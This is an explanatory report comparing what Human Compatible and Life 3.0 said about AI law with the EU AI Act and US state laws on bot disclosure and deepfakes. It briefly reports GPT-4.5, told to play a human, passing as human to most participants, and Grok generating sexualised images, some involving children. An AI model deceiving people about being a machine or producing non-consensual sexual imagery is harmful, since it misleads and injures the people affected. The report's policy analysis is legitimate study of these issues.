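# What Human Compatible and Life 3.0 asked of lawmakers, and what the EU and US states enacted

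## What the two books proposed

AI regulation is the law governing how companies and public authorities build, sell and use artificial intelligence. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and US states passed their first laws on the most powerful models in 2025. Two books for general readers had discussed regulation years earlier, before ChatGPT was released: Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote, with Peter Norvig, the textbook that much of the field learned from.

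Law is a side matter in both books. Human Compatible is about how people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves, and Russell's remedy is an engineering one. Under what he calls the standard model, people give a machine a fixed objective, which it pursues even if they chose it badly. He wants to replace this with machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore ask permission, act cautiously and let people switch them off. He discusses regulation mainly in chapter 4, on misuse, and in a few pages of chapter 10. Life 3.0 ranges from the near-term job market to the far future of the cosmos, and Tegmark discusses law in only part of chapter 3.

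Human Compatible and Life 3.0 argue for some ideas, report others with evident approval as things a legislature has already done, and predict that others will happen. Many more, especially in Life 3.0, are questions left open for the reader. Any comparison with later statutes has to distinguish among these, because an open question proposes nothing that a law could fail to enact.

### What Russell argues for

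*Human Compatible* proposes a new right to "mental security", which Russell defines as "the right to live in a largely true information environment". He intends it to protect people from threats described in Chapter 4: deepfakes (realistic fabricated video or audio of a person), armies of false accounts, and algorithms that learn from each reader's clicks which message will move that reader. Russell presents the right as a counterpart for the mind to the security of person promised in Article 3 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He acknowledges that Article 19 is an obstacle, because it protects the freedom to impart information, including false information. Democracies, the United States in particular, have been reluctant or constitutionally unable to stop people from spreading falsehoods on public matters, and Russell thinks they have naively trusted that the truth will win.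 The one exception he names is Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which requires platforms to take down hate speech and fake news, and he concedes that critics find it unworkable and undemocratic.

Russell suggests two ways to uphold such a right. The first is to supply the system with sources close to ground truth. Notaries do this for property deeds in many countries, and governments or professional societies license them. He thinks formal standards, qualifications and licensing for fact-checkers would do something similar for news. The second is to put a price on lying. Hotel sites that accept reviews only from guests who paid for a room publish far less biased reviews than sites that accept them from anyone, because posting a fraudulent review requires paying for a room.

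After discussing hotel reviews, Russell cautiously turns to legal penalties ("no one wants a Ministry of Truth") and makes a narrow proposal. Many countries and US states already make it illegal to record a telephone call without permission. By the same reasoning, he argues, lawmakers should at least be able to punish people who create "fictitious audio and video recordings of real people".

Weapons aside, this is the plainest request to a legislator in either book. It is also broader than it looks, because the penalty attaches to making the recording, whether or not anyone publishes it or uses it to cheat somebody. Russell mentions no exception for satire or for a person who agrees to the fake. He does not ask for labels on synthetic content. He wants the forger penalized, and points out that the German act applies only to the platform, not to the person who posted the material.

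Later in the same chapter, Russell argues that lifelike robots, if companies sold them as products, would be "a form of dishonesty" because they bypass conscious awareness and work directly on the emotions. He worries most about babies and small children in the care of such machines. He sees "no good reason for robots to have humanoid form" and suggests that a centaur-like body with four legs and two arms might be a good standard, though he does not ask for a statute on robots' form. He does reject a legislative proposal from the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, which had recommended that the most sophisticated robots might one day count as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. He argues that a robot would need to own assets and fear sanctions, and asks of a robot imprisoned for not paying, "why would it care?"

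In chapter 5 Russell considers a ban on developing general-purpose, human-level AI and writes, "I recoil at this prospect." He argues that the economic value of such AI, which he puts at thousands of trillions of dollars, guarantees momentum behind the research. He also argues that progress happens on whiteboards around the world, that nobody knows in advance which equations to forbid, and that work on harmless-looking applications such as game playing or medical diagnosis keeps producing general techniques. In chapter 10 he backs an international campaign against cybercrime, including an expansion of the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on the subject. He sees this as a first step towards stopping criminals and rogue states from releasing AI programs that nobody controls.

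Russell and Tegmark both argue most strongly against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. In chapter 3, Tegmark reprints the open letter against them that he and Russell launched in 2015, which more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed. Russell calls such weapons scalable weapons of mass destruction, because an attacker can do a million times more killing by buying a million times more of them. The AI Act exempts military systems, and the state laws on AI models and chatbots do not cover them, so these statutes contain nothing to compare with the authors' position on weapons.

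### What Russell reports and what he expects

Chapter 10 of *Human Compatible* has a section on the governance of AI. Russell opens it satirically, counting nearly three hundred separate efforts to write ethical principles and describing his inbox as one long invitation to conferences. He then concedes some progress "around the edges". One of his examples is that in California "a new law forbids AI systems to impersonate humans in certain circumstances". He approves only mildly, adding that rules on impersonation and on explaining AI decisions have "some bearing on issues of AI safety and control". He says nothing more about the law.

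Russell is similarly measured about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law of 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Russell thinks this "sounds admirable in principle" but doubts it will change much, because leaving the decision to the machine is often easier, faster and cheaper. He is also sceptical of the supposed right to an explanation. The text he quotes entitles people only to meaningful information about the logic involved, and a company might comply by giving the customer a description of its learning algorithm.

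Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) is about how to keep AI under human control, but he wrote that there were "no implementable recommendations" to make to governments on the subject. He argued that a rule requiring AI systems to be safe and controllable would have no effect, because the terms had no precise meaning and engineers had no widely known method for achieving either.

Russell then imagines a future, a few years on, in which mathematical analysis and working products have both vindicated his design for machines that defer to people. He writes that it might then be feasible to specify software design templates, and applications would have to conform to one of them "in order to be sold or connected to the Internet". Vendors could propose new templates if they supplied proofs that the templates met the requirements of safety and controllability, which by then would be well defined.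 Users would be able to report problems, and there would be a mechanism for updating software that misbehaved. He compares the scheme to the tests that an app must pass before Apple or Google will sell it. He does not say who would write the first templates or do the checking, and the scheme depends on a proof technique that did not exist when he wrote.

Russell next contrasts software with medicine. Drug companies have to show through clinical trials that a product is safe and works before they release it, whereas the rules for the software industry are, in his words, "the empty set". He does not go as far as demanding clinical trials for software. He predicts that the industry will have to accept that its products matter, and that there will be rules against designs that "consistently manipulate preferences or produce addictive behavior". He clearly welcomes this, and he hopes that it will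 not take a "Chernobyl-sized disaster" to overcome the industry's resistance. Because the passage is a forecast, it should be judged by whether it came true.

### Tegmark's questions

In chapter 3 of *Life 3.0*, Tegmark insists that law has to change faster. He cites the ILOVEYOU computer worm of 2000, whose two programmers caused billions of dollars in damage but walked free because the Philippines had no law against writing such programs. He adds that getting more technically minded people into law schools and governments is "probably a smart move for society". He then sets out a series of disputes, most of which he does not try to settle.

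Life 3.0 describes a dispute over whether governments should regulate AI research at all. Tegmark reports that opponents fear rules would delay lifesaving inventions such as self-driving cars and push the best research underground or abroad. He contrasts them with Elon Musk, who argued at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico that what was needed from governments at that stage "isn't oversight but insight". Musk meant technically capable officials who would follow progress and step in later if they saw reason to. He also thought regulation could help the industry, because safety standards that reduce crashes make a public backlash less likely. The most careful companies might then favour rules that force sloppier rivals to match them. Tegmark gives Musk's side more space but endorses neither.

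On liability, Tegmark reports the legal scholar David Vladeck's idea that self-driving cars should hold their own insurance. He then asks whether, if cars can hold policies, machines should also be able to own money and property. If so, a computer could earn money on the stock market and pay people to work for it, and machines might come to own most of the economy. "Is this what we want?" he writes, noting that corporations, which are not human either, already own most of it. He also asks whether machines that own property should be able to vote, given that a program can copy itself almost without limit. Tegmark leaves these questions open, while Russell dismisses electronic persons in a paragraph.

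In *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark asks whether readers would vote for a government that tracks everybody's whereabouts if anyone could fake a realistic video of them committing a crime, since the tracking would always give them an alibi. He comes closer to taking a position on courts, asking whether defendants convicted with the help of a neural network are owed a fuller explanation than "we trained the system on lots of data". His wording leaves little doubt that he thinks they are.

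Life 3.0 comes closest to a programme in its epilogue, where Tegmark presents the Asilomar AI Principles. Participants drew them up at a conference that his institute held at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, and the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90 percent of participants supported. Several deal with themes that later appeared in law. Under these principles, people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. An autonomous system that takes part in a judicial decision should provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. Development teams should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety to compete. Systems that improve or copy themselves rapidly must be subject to "strict safety and control measures".

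The principles would be weak as law because they name no regulator, set no penalty, and use phrases that a court would struggle to apply, such as "commensurate with their expected impact", the standard for mitigating catastrophic risks. In 2018 California's legislature endorsed all 23 in a nonbinding concurrent resolution.

### Did either book ask for bot disclosure or licences?

The passages on law and policy in the original editions of both books contain neither of two specific demands that many readers credit to the books. One is a disclosure duty, a legal requirement to tell people that they are dealing with a machine or with machine-made content. The other is a licence that a developer must obtain from a public authority before building or releasing a system.

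Russell's only comment on disclosure is his sentence about the California law. His complaint about dishonesty concerns humanoid robots. To deal with large numbers of fake accounts, he proposes better reputation systems and a penalty for lying, but no requirement that bots identify themselves. Tegmark imagines a phone call from a friendly human voice "that you can't tell is AI-generated". He treats it as a computer security problem, in which defenders show little sign of beating attackers, and suggests no rule about it.

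Chapter 4 of *Human Compatible* mentions licensing, but for notaries and fact-checkers. The software templates in chapter 10 come closer to licensing AI, but they more closely resemble a conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body checks that a product meets legal requirements before it is sold. Software either fits a template or does not, whereas an official who grants licences can usually weigh the applicant and the circumstances. The templates would also restrict sale and connection to the internet, but not research. Russell does not discuss a licence to train a model, but most of his objections to a ban on research would also apply to one, because the regulator would still have to know in advance which work was dangerous.

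The mistake is understandable, because Russell did ask for such things later. On 25 July 2023 he appeared before a US Senate subcommittee. His written testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), restates the problem of control much as the book does. In his opening statement, *AI Regulation* (2023), he said that people should have "an absolute right to know" whether they are interacting with a person or a machine, and that no algorithm should be able to decide to kill a human being. He also said that systems that break into other computers or replicate themselves should trigger a kill switch, and that systems that break the rules should leave the market. In a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Russell says developers must demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems meet the standard. Both he and Tegmark went on to call for licences.

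In 2019, Russell expected provable safety to come first and enforceable rules to follow. Large language models then reached the public, and in the Senate he called for regulation without waiting for proofs of safety. He still held that provably safe AI would arrive and that governments could then mandate it, but he added, "Until then, we need real regulation".

A new British edition of *Human Compatible*, with an added afterword, appeared on 28 September 2023, two months after the hearing (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2023, *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023*). In its preface, Russell describes the afterword as covering developments between 2019 and 2023. Anyone who quotes the book on regulation therefore needs to check whether the line comes from the original chapters or the later pages, because only the original chapters count as foresight about the laws that followed.

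### How the EU AI Act works

The AI Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a short list of practices outright, including social scoring and certain kinds of harmful manipulation. The next tier, high-risk systems, covers AI used in listed sensitive fields such as hiring, credit, education and policing, or as a safety part of a regulated product such as a medical device. The provider, which develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market, has the heaviest duties. It must manage risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment before sale. The deployer, which uses the system in its work, has lighter duties. Another tier, which includes chatbots and deepfakes, has only disclosure duties, and most other software, such as spam filters, gets almost no new obligations. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other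 companies build into their products.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. The bans began to apply on 2 February 2025, the duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025, and most of the disclosure duties on 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed fields and a year later for safety parts of products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 regulation that amended the Act, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide yearly turnover for a banned practice, €15 million or 3 percent for breaches of most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1 percent for giving the authorities false information. The higher of the two amounts applies, except for small companies, which face the lower.

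### How a state bill passes or dies

The US Congress has passed no general AI statute, so most American AI law comes from the states. A legislator introduces a bill in one of the legislature's two chambers (Nebraska has only one). Committees hold hearings on the bill, amend it, and often drop it without a public vote on its merits. If both chambers pass the same text, the governor can sign it, veto it, or let it become law by not acting before a deadline. Legislators can override a veto, which in California takes two thirds of each chamber. California's legislators have not done so since around 1980, so a veto there is in practice final.

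Sponsors also trim bills in advance to avoid a veto. In New York, the governor can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will pass agreed changes in the next session, so the law that takes effect may differ from the text the two chambers first passed. A federal statute can override state law, which lawyers call preemption.

Set against these procedures, an idea from the books can end in one of five ways:

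- Enacted and in force: a legislature passed a rule that does substantially what the author described, and a regulator or court can apply it now.
- Enacted in weaker form: the rule binds, but it covers fewer people or situations than the author's wording, or asks less of them.
- Enacted but postponed: the rule is on the statute book and its duties start later, as with the AI Act's high-risk rules.
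- Vetoed or withdrawn: a governor refused a bill that both chambers had passed, or the European Commission took back a formal proposal.
- Never adopted: no bill or proposal on the point got that far.

Where an idea had different outcomes in the EU and California, this report gives a separate verdict for each. "Never adopted" means a defeat for a proposal that Russell argued for and a failed prediction for a rule that he only expected. It means neither for most of the ideas Tegmark raised, because he had not asked anyone to legislate them.

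## Telling people that they are talking to a machine

### California's bot law

The California law that Russell mentioned in *Human Compatible* is Senate Bill 1001. The governor signed it on 28 September 2018 and it took effect on 1 July 2019, a few months before the book came out, so Russell was reporting a rule that already existed. He wrote that it applied only in certain circumstances, and those turn out to be very narrow. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), a person breaks the law only if all of these conditions hold:

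- The speaker is a "bot", meaning an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person".
- The bot communicates with someone in California online, that is, on a public-facing website, web application or digital application.
- Whoever uses the bot intends to mislead that person about its artificial identity.
- The user does this in order to deceive the person, knowingly, about the content of the communication.
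- The deception is meant to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

Anyone who discloses that the account is a bot, clearly and conspicuously, escapes liability.

The condition about content makes the law narrower than its title ("Bots: disclosure") suggests. Suppose a shop's bot chats with customers under a woman's name and photograph and describes a mattress accurately. On a literal reading, the shop has done nothing unlawful, because the bot conceals that it is a machine but does not lie about the mattress. The law also doesn't cover most of the fake accounts that worried Russell in his fourth chapter. Bots that deny climate change all day on a social network are selling nothing, so they don't have to disclose that they are bots unless a prosecutor can tie their posts to an election. A person who pastes a chatbot's text into their own account is probably not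 a bot under the law's definition.

The statute doesn't name an enforcer or set a fine. Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*, a law firm's note from 2019, says that private citizens can't sue under the statute, though regulators and plaintiffs might try the state's general unfair competition law instead. No enforcement action seems to have drawn public notice. This is not surprising, because a plaintiff would have to prove what the bot's operator intended, and people fooled by a bot seldom know it. Social networks are best placed to notice bots, but the law doesn't require them to look.

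Legislators have tried to widen it. Assembly Bill 410, by Lori Wilson, would have added accounts run by generative AI to the definitions and, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex, required a bot to disclose before any interaction that it is not human. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records that the Assembly passed the bill by 77 votes to 2 on 3 June 2025 and that a Senate committee approved it 13 to 0 in July. The Senate Appropriations Committee then put it on the suspense file, which is for bills that cost money, and held it there on 29 August, the last action LegiScan lists.

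In 2018 Google demonstrated an assistant called Duplex that telephoned restaurants to book tables for its users. It spoke in a human voice, with pauses and "ums", and the people who answered seemed not to realise they were talking to a machine. SB 1001 doesn't cover a call like this from an AI agent to a restaurant in Los Angeles. A telephone line is not a website or an application, and the agent doesn't deceive anyone about the content of its request, since the user does want the table. AB 410 would not have extended the law to telephone calls, because the text in the California Legislature's *California AB 410* (2025) kept the same definition of "online".

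### Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act

Under the EU rule, as worded in the European Commission's *Article 50*, the provider of an AI system "intended to interact directly with natural persons" must design it so that those people are informed that they are dealing with AI. The duty applies without proof of intent to mislead and to conversations on any subject, not only sales or elections. It covers systems that speak on the telephone as well as those that display text on a screen.

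The details come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before the duty began to apply, but delayed formal adoption until the other language versions were ready, according to the covering communication (European Commission, 2026). Those versions are now on the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) page, last updated on 5 November. The guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what Article 50 means, and a company that disagrees with the Commission can argue its case there.

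The Commission says the duty applies only to systems that meet four conditions. The system must be AI, which excludes out-of-office emails and bots that follow fixed rules. It must be meant for a two-way exchange, so a spam filter does not count. The exchange must be direct, so the duty does not apply when a customer service worker reads an AI's suggestions, edits them and sends the reply. And the system must be interacting with a person, not another program. Companies based outside the EU are covered if people in the EU use their system's output, and open-source systems are not exempt.

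The notice has to reach the person by the start of the first interaction. Providers may choose the form, but the European Commission lists several that are insufficient when used alone: a line in the terms and conditions, an invisible watermark, the word "assistant", a banner saying that services on the website use AI, and a technical remark that the system uses LLMs. One prominent notice is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders where people may become distressed or attached, as with AI companions, and where mistaking the system for a person could harm their finances or health. Whenever someone asks the system what it is, or appears confused, it must disclose again that it is AI.

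#### The exceptions

A provider may leave out the notice if it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission says that general knowledge of chatbots is not enough, because it does not help a person recognise one. Otherwise the exception would cover almost every case, since by 2026 nearly everyone knows that chatbots exist. The Commission limits the exception to cases that leave "almost no doubt". The provider must consider who will actually use the system, and if children or elderly people are likely to be among them, it must assume a less observant average user.

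In the Commission's examples, a coding assistant sold only to professional developers needs no notice, and neither does a character in a single-player video game if every player can tell it is computer-controlled. A helpdesk chatbot on a public website needs one, and so does a robotic pet that closely resembles the real animal. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) expects uncertainty about cases the examples don't cover, and warns that the national authorities who apply the rule may sometimes disagree.

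The other exception covers systems that the law authorises to detect, investigate or prosecute crime, including AI agents used undercover. It does not cover a police chatbot that the public uses to report crimes.

#### Enforcement

The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to every system within its scope, including those already on sale. The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change it. National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, do most of the enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the EU's AI Office takes over when a chatbot's maker also built the general-purpose model it runs on, and when the chatbot is part of one of the largest online platforms or search engines. Since the largest chatbot companies build on their own models, the AI Office oversees much of the public's daily contact with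 AI. Breaches carry the Act's middle band of fines, up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover. Anyone affected can lodge a complaint, and the authorities can also act without one.

If the restaurant were in Lyon, the EU rule would apply, because the European Commission lists making bookings among the tasks that bring an AI agent under it. The person who answers the telephone works for a business but is still a natural person, so the agent must tell them in words, at the start of the call, that it is an AI. A distinctive tone would not be enough. If the provider cannot predict whether its agent will reach a human or another machine, it must build the agent to identify itself wherever a human is reasonably likely to be present. The duty falls on the provider, not on the diner who sent the agent.

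The Commission adds that the agent must disclose on whose behalf it is calling. This goes further than Article 50(1), which requires only that people learn they are dealing with AI. A provider whose agent said only "I am an AI assistant" could reasonably argue that it had complied, because non-binding guidelines cannot create a new duty. But knowing whom the agent is calling for may be more useful to the restaurant, which needs someone to hold responsible if nobody turns up.

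### Other American states

Several other states have passed general disclosure laws, but none is as broad as the European one. The table gives each law's main duty as enacted and shows how it would apply to the same telephone call.

| State law | Main duty | An AI agent phones a restaurant to book |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, in force 2020 | Close to SB 1001: no undisclosed bots online, with intent to mislead, to promote a sale or sway a vote | Not covered, because the call is not online |
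| Utah, 2024, narrowed in 2025 | A business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose it if the consumer clearly asks. Licensed professions must disclose it unprompted in high-risk interactions | Probably not covered, because the agent is acting for the customer |
| Maine, 2025 | No use of a chatbot in trade with a consumer in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it human, unless the business gives clear notice | Probably not covered, for the same reason |

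Utah and Maine wrote their laws to protect consumers from businesses, but when a consumer's own software makes the call, it is the business that doesn't know it is talking to a machine. If the restaurant used an AI to answer its telephone, Maine would require it to tell the diner whenever the voice could pass for a person, while Utah would require this only if the diner asked. Maine's test is stricter because it depends on the effect on a reasonable listener, regardless of what the business intended. Laws on companion chatbots, such as California's, have separate disclosure requirements.

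### Russell's later demand

Two years after *Human Compatible*, Russell wanted much more than he had asked for in the book. He told the *Guardian* in October 2021, in an interview reposted by the blog Ethical Psychology, that EU legislation banning machines from impersonating humans should be adopted around the world. The AI Act was then only a proposal, and on this point the Commission had proposed a disclosure duty. In his 2023 Senate testimony, Russell put the right to know whether one is talking to a machine first on his list of measures and called it absolute.

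Article 50(1) comes close to what he asked for, and his later demand is enacted and in force in the EU, though the article falls short of an absolute right in a few respects. An AI agent working undercover for the police may pass for human. People deceived by a machine can complain to an authority, but the Act gives them no claim to compensation. Once a system has disclosed that it is a machine, it may still use a human name, voice and small talk. His wider demand has been met less fully, since the American state laws are a weaker form of the rule and Congress has passed no equivalent.

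The Act also lets companies sell robots with lifelike faces, the thing Russell objected to most strongly in Human Compatible. Under the Commission's guidelines, humanoid robots and robotic companion pets need a notice telling people what they are. Russell complained that a lifelike robot affects people's emotions below conscious awareness, but a notice works only if people consciously understand it. A two-year-old cared for by a humanoid robot will get nothing from the notice, however child-friendly the wording.

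### The free-speech objection

American free speech law is a major reason SB 1001 is narrow. An early version applied to all bots, and legislators cut it back to commercial and electoral speech. While the bill was pending, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, and his colleague Madeline Lamo argued in BuzzFeed News that even the reduced version might go too far.

Calo and Lamo objected to a blanket disclosure rule because a government has to fit a speech rule to the harm it wants to prevent. They conceded that the case for disclosure looks easy at first, since it neither censors a bot nor identifies its owner. But a blanket rule would require an artist who uses bots to explore the boundary between people and machines to reveal which is which, and they could see no public interest that justified this. Limiting the rule to sales and votes helps, but officials would then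 have to decide which posts seek to "influence a vote", and Calo and Lamo expected them to overreach.

Calo and Lamo's strongest objection was that the bills could threaten anonymity. Neither the California bill nor a similar federal one by Senator Dianne Feinstein set up a way to check whether an account was a bot, so someone whose account was mistaken for an unlabelled bot might have to reveal their identity to prove they were human. They also doubted that labels would do much about Russian interference like that in the 2016 election, which had prompted both bills, because hundreds of bots can push a fringe opinion into the trending list even if each one is labelled. They preferred to let platforms and browser tools filter bots, and to hold platforms responsible if they did too little.

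The anonymity problem depends on whom the law regulates. SB 1001 regulates the person behind an account, so a dispute about the account becomes a dispute about that person. Article 50(1) regulates the company that makes the system, so a regulator can test a chatbot without asking any speaker to identify themselves. This helps less with an anonymous account of unknown origin, because an investigator must still find out what is running it.

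The artist is a weaker example against the laws that states passed, because none of them would cover a bot that sells nothing and campaigns for nobody. American constitutional law also gives legislators more room to regulate commercial speech. Since the Supreme Court decided *Zauderer* in 1985, states have been able to require advertisers to include plain factual information, and "You are talking to a machine" looks like a fact of that kind. Utah and Maine regulated only consumer dealings, where this argument is strongest. A state that copied Article 50(1) in full would also be regulating private and political conversation, and could expect to face Calo and Lamo's objection in court.

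Their last point, about scale, was right, and it is still a valid objection to the European rule. A notice protects a person in a conversation, but it does not stop ten thousand labelled accounts from making an unpopular view look popular. Russell's remedies for fake accounts in *Human Compatible*, better reputation systems and penalties for lying, address this problem more directly than any disclosure law does.

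### Does disclosure change anything?

Calo and Lamo opened their article by remarking that a notice of human authorship wasn't quite necessary yet, because machines could not write a convincing opinion piece. That was true in 2018. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had participants hold two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then say which was the person. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a humanlike character, participants picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same instruction, scored 56 percent, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, scored 23 percent. GPT-4.5 did much worse without the instruction, so the deception depended partly on how the system was set up. That is a reason to put the duty to disclose on the company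 instead of relying on people to recognize a machine.

The best-known evidence on whether people act differently once they know they are talking to a machine predates large language models. In a field experiment reported in *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a tightly scripted sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed what it was before the conversation began, purchases fell by more than 79.7 percent.

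If disclosure loses that many sales, a company that volunteers it will lose business to one that keeps quiet, which is a strong argument for making disclosure compulsory. Luo and colleagues also found that disclosing later in the call reduced the loss, but Article 50 rules this out by requiring notice at the first interaction. The effect may be smaller now, because customers with previous experience of AI reacted less strongly in 2019, and most people have had far more of it since.

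Labels do much less when a machine's message is meant to change someone's mind. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. The label did not significantly change that effect, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

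The experiment used a single written message, and a long conversation with a companion or a sales agent might go differently. Even so, the result is a problem for the EU's stated purpose, which is to let people adjust how far they trust what a system tells them. A clearer notice would not easily fix this, because participants were persuaded even though 94.6 percent of those who saw a label believed it. Customers in the sales experiment used the same kind of knowledge to decide whether to deal with the machine at all. A disclosure duty seems better suited to protecting that decision than to protecting people's opinions.

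## Penalties and labels for faked recordings

A faked recording can do the most harm to the person whose face or voice it copies, even if that person never sees it. Russell wanted the law to be able to punish whoever made it. Since *Human Compatible* appeared, legislators have required labels on fakes, required platforms to remove them, and punished the people responsible. The EU relies mainly on labels and bans AI tools that make sexual fakes. American states began with punishment, and Congress later added a removal requirement.

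### Marks and labels

The AI Act divides labelling duties between providers and deployers. Under Article 50(2), the provider of a system that generates audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. The law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) notes that the marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. A provider might attach metadata or hide a watermark in the pixels or sound, but a screenshot discards metadata and heavy editing can destroy a watermark. Article 50(2) exempts standard editing that does not substantially alter the original, and CMS (2026), another law firm, gives minor cropping, colour correction and AI-assisted translation as examples.

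People looking at a picture can't see that mark. Under Article 50(4), the deployer must clearly tell people, no later than when they first see or hear a deepfake, that it is artificial. The Act's definition of a deepfake is wider than Russell's category because it covers objects, places and events as well as people. One of CMS's examples is an altered product photograph that gives a false impression of the goods. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a disclosure, unless a person has genuinely reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. For evidently artistic or satirical work, the deployer need only disclose that it is faked in a way that does not spoil the work.

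Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) gives separate timetables for deployers and providers. Deployers have had to label deepfakes since 2 August 2026, with no grace period. Providers had to mark the output of new systems from the same day, but the Digital Omnibus gave them until 2 December to do so for older systems. That deadline has passed, so both duties now apply in full.

A voluntary code of practice, published in final form on 10 June 2026, explains how to comply. The European Commission and the board of national AI authorities accept it as adequate proof of compliance. Companies that don't sign must prove compliance some other way and may receive more requests for information. The first list of signatories had more than 180 organisations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Under the code, text shorter than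 200 tokens (fragments of words, roughly 150 English words in total) needs no watermark. Article 50(2) has no such exception, but text watermarks usually work by slightly biasing the choice of words, and a short passage has too few words for the bias to be detected.

California has a narrower marking law, the AI Transparency Act (SB 942), which covers companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are available to the public in the state. They must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and offer a free tool that checks whether their system made a given file. The act does not cover text. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation. The act was due to start on 1 January 2026, but Assembly Bill 853 postponed it to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply. The same bill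 requires large online platforms, from 2027, to show users the origin data attached to a file.

Labels suit a company that uses a synthetic actor in an advertisement and has no reason to hide it, but a blackmailer will not add one. Article 50(4) makes it an offence for him to omit the label if he counts as a deployer, but the Act excludes people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. In any case, he could lawfully have made the same fake with a label.

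### The EU ban on sexual fakes

"Nudification" apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Euronews (2026) reports that by early January 2026 Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, dozens of them involving children. The European Commission opened a formal investigation, and X restricted the tool. In July the EU used the Digital Omnibus to add two practices to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

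The first ban covers AI systems that generate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks these rules only if producing such material is the system's intended purpose, or if such output is a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it. William Fry doubts that a ban in the terms of use would be a sufficient safeguard by itself. A deployer breaks the rules only by intentionally using a system to make the prohibited material.

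The recitals (explanatory preamble) of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the limits of the ban on intimate images. Realism depends on the person's face, voice or body, not the setting. A believable nude of a minister on the Moon would therefore count, but a cartoon of the same scene would not. Clothes try-on apps that expose nothing remain lawful. Adjusting the contrast of an existing intimate picture is also lawful because it reveals nothing more.

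On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to stop nudification apps spreading through their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so providers must still judge for themselves how much protection is adequate. Breaches of the ban fall into the Act's highest band of fines.

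The ban does not cover a schoolboy who uses an app to make a fake nude of a classmate, because his use is personal. Such cases fall to national criminal law, which the EU is harmonising separately. A 2024 directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making a sexual fake of a person without consent and then making it public, where this is likely to cause serious harm.

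### American penalties and the 48-hour rule

Most American states now punish sexual deepfakes, and more than half regulate deepfakes in election campaigns. Texas adopted both kinds of law early. Its 2019 law makes it a crime to create a deepfake video and have it published within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. A 2023 law makes it a crime to knowingly produce or distribute a sexually explicit deepfake video of someone without that person's consent. In 2025 New Jersey went beyond sex and elections and made it a crime to generate deceptive audio or video to commit or further another offence.

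Lawmakers have treated voices separately, partly because musicians asked them to. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 extended the state's property right in a person's name and likeness to the voice, including simulations of it. Singers can sue anyone who knowingly makes an unauthorised imitation available to the public, or anyone who supplies a tool whose main purpose is to produce such imitations. Commentary and parody are exempt to the extent that the First Amendment protects them.

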